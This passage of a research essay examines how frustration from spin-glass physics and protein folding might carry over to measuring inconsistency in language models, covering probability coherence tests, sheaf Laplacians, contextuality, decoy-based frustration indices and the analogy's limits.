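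Potash asked seven current models each question in a separate call. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, both less than two percentage points. It was 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. All seven models did well on artificial problems that stated every number. The largest gaps came from claims made of several linked parts, with the probabilities described only in words. On these, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The same two models had gaps of only 0.075 and 0.11 on verbal problems about which of three faults a machine had, so the use of words alone was not the main difficulty.

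Some gaps come only from how a question is worded. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three ways and estimated how much of the gap remained after removing the variation between wordings. The remaining gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's was not clearly different from zero. Averaging answers across wordings would remove much of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's.

Larger gaps between a model's direct and implied answers went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly automatic, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The check is therefore useful even when the right answer is unknown, but it does not show which estimate is wrong. When Gemini's gap was large, its direct answer was usually worse. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the implied answer had the larger error on average.

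The measured inconsistency also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a violation of 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B when the probabilities are taken from the model's first output token, and 0.122 when the model outputs each probability as a number. The weights are the same in both cases, so neither figure measures a contradiction in the weights alone.

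Different rules also give very different failure rates. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the rule that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A. Three never broke it, and the worst broke it in 10% of cases. The same five models were tested on a second rule, that a probability should change steadily in one direction as a "dose" increases, and they reversed the expected order in 28–33% of cases. Logic requires this second rule only if the questions describe nested events. Otherwise the rule is an expectation about the world, and a reversal need not be a contradiction.

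### Sheaves

A *sheaf* on a graph can describe both frustrated loops and preference cycles. It gives each node a space of vectors and each edge a space in which the two ends can be compared. Linear maps translate the vectors at the ends into that shared space. Sloboda (2026), in *Sheaf-Laplacian Obstruction and Projection Hardness*, defines the inconsistency energy as

E = Σ |ρᵤxᵤ − ρᵥxᵥ|²

where the sum runs over the edges, xᵤ and xᵥ are the vectors at the two ends, and ρᵤ and ρᵥ are the maps. The energy is zero exactly when every pair of neighbours agrees after translation. The matrix that gives this energy is the *sheaf Laplacian*. Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf theory*, describe the zero-energy states as states of consensus.

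Frustrated loops appear when every vector is a single number and every map multiplies by +1 or −1. The energy is then

E = Σ (xᵢ − σᵢⱼxⱼ)²

where σᵢⱼ is the sign of the coupling. For spins, each satisfied coupling contributes 0 and each violated one contributes 4. Going around a frustrated loop multiplies the starting value by −1, so perfect agreement requires x = −x. The only solution is zero everywhere, which is not a spin configuration.

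This version also gives a lower bound on frustration that takes little compute. The energy of any n spins is at least n times the Laplacian's smallest eigenvalue. For the all-negative triangle, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 4, so the energy is at least 3. Each violated coupling adds 4 to the energy, so at least 3/4 of a coupling, and therefore at least one whole coupling, must be violated. For larger networks, this bound would complement the upper bound from Wendin and colleagues' heuristic.

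Preference cycles correspond to a different question about a sheaf, which is whether any values at the nodes can produce the difference required along each edge when all the maps are +1. *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility* (Motta, Mambelli and Rozza, 2026) shows that on a triangle, such values exist only if the required differences sum to zero around the loop. Mathematicians detect this kind of obstruction with the sheaf's *first cohomology*, which is nonzero when some set of required differences cannot come from any values at the nodes.

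Motta and colleagues then replace one of the maps with multiplication by a number λ. Setting λ = −1 gives a frustrated triangle. But for every λ other than 1, the first cohomology is zero, because for any set of required differences, there are node values that produce them. Checking only for nonzero first cohomology would therefore miss the frustrated triangle.

The recent papers differ in how much they test. Ayzenberg and colleagues provide a survey, definitions and mathematical results. Sloboda's experiments use synthetic data with known answers. Motta and colleagues checked all 15,625 inputs to a small formal model of communicating agents. The best system limited to pairwise communication correctly classified 88.80% of the inputs as consistent or inconsistent, one more input than a system that always gave the more common answer. An operation that combined information from all the agents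 made no errors.

Wu, Xie and Li (2026), in *Cohomological Obstructions to Global Counterfactuals*, report experiments on gene activity in single cells. Their motivating example has two causal routes from A to C, one pushing C towards +4 and the other towards −4. They call such systems "geometrically frustrated". The conflict exists because each arrow specifies a value for C on its own. An ordinary causal model gives C a single equation with both causes as inputs, so opposite pushes can cancel.

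One could apply the energy to a language model by assigning each node the model's representation of a concept in a different context. If the researcher fitted the maps to those same representations, a high energy would mean only that the fit was poor. The energy can reveal a contradiction only if the maps specify which representations should agree, and how.

### Contextuality

Data are *contextual* if no single joint distribution can reproduce the statistics from every context, as with the boxes in Specker's parable. Motta and colleagues describe how Abramsky and Brandenburger expressed this with sheaves, where each context supplies local data and contextuality means that those data do not fit together globally. A later test based on cohomology can prove that data are contextual but misses some contextual data.

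The same test on a language model would use three yes-or-no statements, presented two at a time in separate conversations. A positive result would show only that one answer depends on which other statement is in the prompt, not that the model stores contradictory beliefs. For example, a model might ignore the content and always answer yes to the first statement and no to the second. If the order is random, it says yes to each statement half the time, whichever statement it is paired with, and its two answers always differ. Shavit's formula for the share of responses that no fixed set of answers can reproduce then gives 100%, the strongest possible contextuality, even though the model has no beliefs about the statements. Analysing each order separately would reveal this pattern.

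Language models may also break the formula's condition that each answer has the same average in both of its contexts. Potash's results show that a model's probability for X can depend on whether someone asks for it directly or derives it from other answers. No joint distribution reproduces those answers either, in this case because the average differs between contexts.

### Linking answers to activations

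All the language-model measurements above use outputs, so they do not locate a conflict inside the network. Concept frustration is measured from activations, but finding it does not show that the model's answers contradict one another.

Preference cycles offer a practical way to connect behaviour to mechanism. Chawla and colleagues use "preference" only to describe behaviour, but they suggest that future work could study activations to test whether the orderings they infer are real. One could start with a cycle that persists across wordings and positions, then look for features that are active when the model's choices follow one ordering and inactive when they follow another. If those features cause the conflict, suppressing them should make the choices follow the remaining ordering and remove the cycle. If the cycle survived, those features would not explain the conflict, though the mixture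 of orderings might still predict the model's choices well.

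## Where does the physics analogy break down?

Outside magnetism, frustration is best established as a practical diagnostic in the study of protein folding. Researchers use it to locate specific conflicts within individual molecules, and they have compared the results with experiments. Their work therefore provides a standard for judging how well frustration works as a diagnostic for neural networks.

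### Minimal frustration

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a specific shape called its native state. Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987), in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, started from the puzzle that folding takes between a millisecond and 100 seconds or longer, which is slower than a simple slide downhill in energy but far too fast for a random search. A chain of 100 residues has about 10¹⁰⁴ conformations if each residue has about ten alternatives to its native state.

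Bryngelson and Wolynes's model adds up the energies of single residues, neighbours along the chain, and pairs that are far apart on the chain but close together in space. The energies of non-native interactions are random, as in a spin glass. Native interactions all have a lower energy than the average non-native one. Under their *principle of minimal frustration*, most interactions in a natural protein favour the same shape. The chain folds if the native interactions have a large enough energy advantage, but if the random energies dominate, it freezes into a misfolded shape that differs between identical chains.

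### Scoring contacts against decoys

Ferreiro, Hegler and colleagues (2007), in *Localizing frustration in native proteins and protein assemblies*, turned this principle into a score for each contact between two residues:

1. Calculate the energy of the protein in its native state.
2. Replace the two residues with other amino acids, drawn at random according to how common each is in that protein, and recalculate the energy. Repeat this to get 1,000 *decoys*.
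3. Subtract the native energy from the average decoy energy and divide by the decoys' standard deviation.

The result is the *local frustration index*. A contact is minimally frustrated if it scores at least 0.78, highly frustrated if below −1, and neutral in between. The upper threshold comes from folding theory and a rough estimate of the entropy each residue loses when the protein folds. A score below −1 means the native pair is more than one standard deviation worse than the average replacement.

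The frustration index that Ferreiro and colleagues use for proteins doesn't involve loops. They note that frustration is easy to locate in a magnet because its spins have only two values, whereas a protein's shape varies continuously. They therefore ask whether a contact is unusually bad for its position, a question that also makes sense for systems whose interactions have no signs.

They scored the contacts in 314 protein domains. The last row of this table is a simple null model, which assumes that native pairs are random draws too and that the energies follow a bell curve:

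| Contacts | Minimally frustrated | Neutral | Highly frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Through water | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| All | about 40% | about 50% | about 10% |
| Expected by chance | 22% | 62% | 16% |

Direct contacts are much less frustrated than chance would predict, while contacts through water are close to chance.

### Checks against experiments

The highly frustrated contacts clustered on the protein's surface, often near places where it binds another molecule. When Ferreiro and colleagues included that molecule in the calculation, about 25% of the contacts near the binding site became less frustrated and about 7% became more frustrated. A patch can look strained because the calculation leaves out the molecule that normally covers it. This result is the closest precedent for using frustration to find a missing concept. However, some clusters were not near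 any known binding site. Ferreiro and colleagues suggest that these may bind unknown partners or help the protein change shape, an explanation that is hard to rule out.

*Local frustration around enzyme active sites* (Freiberger, Guzovsky and colleagues, 2019) examined 907 enzymes, using active sites that other researchers had established by experiment. Highly frustrated contacts were unusually common around the residues that carry out the chemical reaction, but not around randomly chosen residues. This result depends on the decoys. With decoys that also changed the distance between the residues and their surroundings, most highly frustrated contacts were scarcer than average around the active sites.

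Parra and Ferreiro (2025), in *Frustration, dynamics and catalysis*, say that there is still "no definitive way" to measure local frustration in proteins, but they describe independent support for the pattern. Mutations at active sites often make a protein more stable, while mutations elsewhere usually make it less stable. Sumida and colleagues used a design program to choose new sequences for the shape of a virus enzyme. The new versions were more stable but no longer worked. To keep the enzyme active, they had to preserve the catalytic residues and at least half of the most conserved ones. Sumida and colleagues did not measure frustration, so the link to it is Parra and Ferreiro's interpretation.

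*SF-Cluster* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted frustration with experiments that mutate a protein at many positions and measure the effect. On average across eight experiments, the most frustrated residues coincided with functional sites 3.29 times as often as expected. The excess was significant in five of the eight, but three of those five used the same protein. For calmodulin, a protein that responds to calcium, none of the most frustrated residues were at functional sites.

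Cao and colleagues also used frustration to choose which related sequences to give to the structure predictor AlphaFold2, hoping to recover a protein's alternative shapes. For proteins that change shape when another molecule binds, the share of successful predictions rose from 27% with an earlier method to 43%. But a control with shuffled frustration values worked almost as well. Most of the gain came from choosing larger, more varied sets of sequences, which the control also did.

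Protein researchers usually take a highly frustrated contact as a sign that evolution selected the site for something other than stability, rather than as a mistake. Frustration in a neural network could also be useful, as it is in any ReLU network that computes exclusive-or.

### Is the energy known in advance?

Ferreiro and colleagues took their energy function from earlier work on predicting protein structures, so they did not adjust it to make binding sites stand out. They warn that a poor energy function can make contacts look frustrated when they are not. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* (2020) addressed this concern by repeating the analysis with a more detailed function that includes every atom, and again found that highly frustrated contacts were a minority and mostly at the surface.

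Researchers have to estimate the couplings between a network's concepts, and small errors add up around a loop. Suppose two features have a true correlation of 0.01, measured on 10,000 inputs. The standard error is also about 0.01, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. If all three relations in a triangle are this weak and their errors are independent, the product of the signs is wrong 34% of the time, so about a third of the triangles in a perfectly balanced system would look frustrated.

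Estimated couplings can still be useful if researchers can check them. *Sequence-based calculation of local energetic frustration in proteins* (2025) relies on the fact that residues in contact tend to change together during evolution. Researchers can infer couplings from these joint changes, which is the inverse Ising problem with twenty amino acids in place of two spin values. They can then check whether strongly coupled residues touch in the protein's known structure. The same check isn't available for concepts, because they have no known structure.

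The variables also depend on how the features are chosen. Researchers studying a protein agree on its residues, but two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn quite different features. One might have separate features for "cat", "dog" and "horse", which exclude each other and form a frustrated triangle. Another might have one feature for "cat" and one for "dog or horse", which are too few to form a loop. Merging or splitting features can therefore create or remove a loop, whereas relabelling a spin never changes a loop's sign.

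### Does the system lower the energy?

A protein moves towards lower energy, so frustration has physical effects. Conflicting interactions slow folding or make the native state less stable, and an experimenter can test this by changing a residue.

A standard feedforward network computes each layer once and then stops. It has no relaxation process through which a violated coupling between two concepts could change either of them. Training does lower a loss, but the variables it adjusts are the weights, not the concepts.

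Some researchers do describe transformers in terms of energy. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) treats both attention and the feedforward layers between attention steps as Hopfield networks with continuous values. It also cites Hoover and colleagues' *energy transformer*, which processes a sequence by lowering a single energy. For a network built this way, it makes sense to ask which terms of the energy stay unsatisfied.

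For other networks, the existence of some energy means little, because one can always be constructed. If a network turns an input x into f(x), its output minimises the energy |y − f(x)|² over all possible outputs y. That energy has a single term, which reaches zero, so it contains no frustration. Applying the theory to concepts requires an energy made up of relations between concepts, and evidence that the network lowers it. The spin model of GPT-2's attention heads came with no such evidence.

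### Are the couplings symmetric?

In a magnet, one coupling acts on both spins, but attention compares the query of one token with the key of another, so swapping their roles usually changes the score. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) explains why this asymmetry is useful with the sentences "the bank approved the loan" and "the loan approved the bank". A symmetric table of which words occur together cannot distinguish them, because both sentences contain the same pairs.

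Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured how symmetric this comparison is in trained models. They multiplied the query and key weights into a single matrix for each layer and gave it a score, which is positive if the matrix is mostly symmetric, negative if it is mostly antisymmetric and near zero if it is random:

| Model | Training task | Median symmetry score |
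|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | fill in missing words | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-large | fill in missing words | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | predict the next token | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | predict the next token | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | predict the next token | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | predict the next token | 0.00 |

Saponati and colleagues say that a perfectly symmetric matrix scores 1, but their printed formula gives 2, so the exact scale is unclear. On either scale, a score of zero means the symmetric and antisymmetric parts are equally strong. Models that predict the next token also have a stronger asymmetry, because earlier tokens can influence later ones but not the reverse.

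With one-way influences, there may be no energy at all. Suppose unit A always copies B, while B always takes the opposite value to A:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +1 | +1 |
| B updates | +1 | −1 |
| A updates | −1 | −1 |
| B updates | −1 | +1 |
| A updates | +1 | +1 |

After four flips the units are back where they started. If every flip lowered an energy, the starting state would have a lower energy than itself, which is impossible. A Hopfield network avoids such cycles because its couplings are symmetric.

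A heater warms a room, and a warm room makes the thermostat turn off the heater. These two influences have opposite signs, so their product is −1, as in a frustrated loop. Here the negative product means negative feedback, which is often useful and isn't contradictory. Replacing both influences with their average would give a coupling of zero and hide the interaction. Averaging the Llama 3 matrices in the same way would discard about half of their total squared strength.

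A single pass through a transformer cannot cycle like this because it never returns to an earlier layer. Cycling is possible when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

### Are pairs enough?

Bryngelson and Wolynes built their energy from single residues and pairs. Concepts can conflict in threes without any sign of it in the pairs. Take three yes-or-no concepts with the rule

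x XOR y XOR z = 1

which holds when an odd number of them are 1. Four combinations satisfy it: 100, 010, 001 and 111. If these are equally common, each concept is present half the time and every pair takes the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. All three correlations are therefore zero.

A staircase light with two switches can follow this rule. Let x and y be 1 when the switches are up, and z be 1 when the light is on. The light is on exactly when the switches are in the same position. The position of one switch gives no information about the light, but the positions of both determine whether it is on.

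An Ising model fitted to these data would have no fields or couplings, so it would give all eight combinations the same probability, although four of them never occur. The opposite rule, with the light on when the switches differ, gives the same fitted model. If a network had learned one rule from some texts and the opposite rule from others, no measurement on pairs of variables could reveal the conflict.

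The loop test does extend to rules of this kind if they are known. Consider three rules:

- x XOR y XOR z = 1
- x XOR y XOR w = 0
- z XOR w = 0

The XOR of the left-hand sides is 0 because every variable appears twice, but the XOR of the right-hand sides is 1. The rules therefore contradict each other. A frustrated loop is the special case in which every rule has two variables. Linear algebra quickly finds contradictions among thousands of such rules, but a researcher would first have to discover which rules the network follows.

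Exclusive-or is an extreme case. Pairwise interactions accounted for most of the statistical dependence among neurons in the salamander retina, and they may also be enough for many sets of features.

### Is the disorder random?

Physicists cannot measure every coupling in a piece of metal, so they study random couplings with the same statistics. This works because many properties are *self-averaging*, meaning that they are nearly the same for almost all large samples. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (Mézard, 2023) gives the example of two pieces of copper with 1% manganese, which respond to a magnetic field in the same way even though their atoms are in different places.

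According to Mézard, most of this theory assumes that the couplings are drawn independently from one distribution. Even a little structure makes the mathematics much harder. No one had exactly solved the Edwards–Anderson model at the time, although its only structure is that spins interact with their neighbours on a grid.

A network's weights come from training on data with much more structure. Mézard describes three kinds:

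- **Few effective dimensions.** MNIST images have 784 pixels, but the distances between neighbouring images suggest that they vary in only about 15 independent ways.
- **Long-range correlations.** The word that helps most to predict the next one may be several pages earlier.
- **Hierarchy.** A lecture hall contains students, who have heads, which have eyes.

The *hidden manifold model* is one attempt to include the first kind. It generates each data point by mixing a few random numbers and applying a nonlinear function. Physicists can analyse simple networks trained on such data because the inputs to the hidden units become approximately Gaussian. But as Mézard points out, the model is then equivalent to one with Gaussian inputs, which limits how much structure it can represent. He called the first models of hierarchical data "rather rudimentary".

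Later work has made some progress, including Alemanno's theory of attention over noisy examples. Bai describes a replica analysis by Nicoletti and colleagues of Hopfield networks with vector-valued neurons, which are closer to a transformer's activations than single-bit neurons are. Both settings are still much simpler than language.

A trained network's weights stay fixed, but the influence of one concept on another can depend on the input, because ReLUs switch connections on and off and attention reweights the tokens. Couplings averaged over many inputs may therefore not match the couplings for any single input.

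Protein sequences are not random either, because evolution selected them. Bryngelson and Wolynes dealt with this by treating only the non-native interactions as random and giving the native ones a fixed advantage. A theory of trained networks could similarly separate a few learned patterns from a random background. Barney and colleagues saw something like this early in the training of small digit classifiers.

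### What can still carry over?

Physics also has tools for systems that break these conditions. Much of spin-glass theory deals with materials that never reach equilibrium, as Mézard explains. It compares the correlation between a system's states at two times with the system's response to a small push in between. In a *kinetic Ising model*, each spin's next value depends on the current values of the others, and the influence between two spins can differ in each direction. Researchers can fit such a model to a sequence of states without assuming an energy function. For three-way interactions, they can use models like the spherical 3-spin glass. With each of these extensions, the simple loop test no longer applies or no longer means the same thing.

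The frustration index is defined for any table of signed relations, whether or not the system has dynamics that lower an energy. For example, Wendin and colleagues proved a link between frustrated loops and monotone responses that does not depend on temperature or relaxation. But their result concerns the direction of a network's response, and any link to contradictory concepts would need a separate argument.

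The decoy method may be the easiest part to copy. For a frustrated triple of features, one could measure the strength of the conflict, replace one feature in turn with many others that are active equally often, and express the original strength in standard deviations from the decoys' average. Matching how often the features are active would keep rare features from standing out only because they are rare. Freiberger and colleagues' results suggest that a different kind of decoy could reverse the conclusion, so it would be worth trying several kinds.

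The thresholds would have to be much stricter than for proteins. A protein domain typically has hundreds of contacts, but a dictionary of 32,768 features has almost six trillion triples. If the scores followed a bell curve, about eight billion triples would be more than three standard deviations above average by chance.

Researchers would also need independent data to compare the frustration scores with. *Explainable AI reveals the allosteric blind spot in protein-ligand binding predictions* (2026) calculated frustration from protein structures alone, without using the prediction results the scores were meant to explain. Freiberger and colleagues could likewise compare their scores with catalytic residues others had already identified. No similar catalogue exists for conflicts among a large language model's concepts, so a first test would probably need networks in which researchers had planted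 the conflicts.
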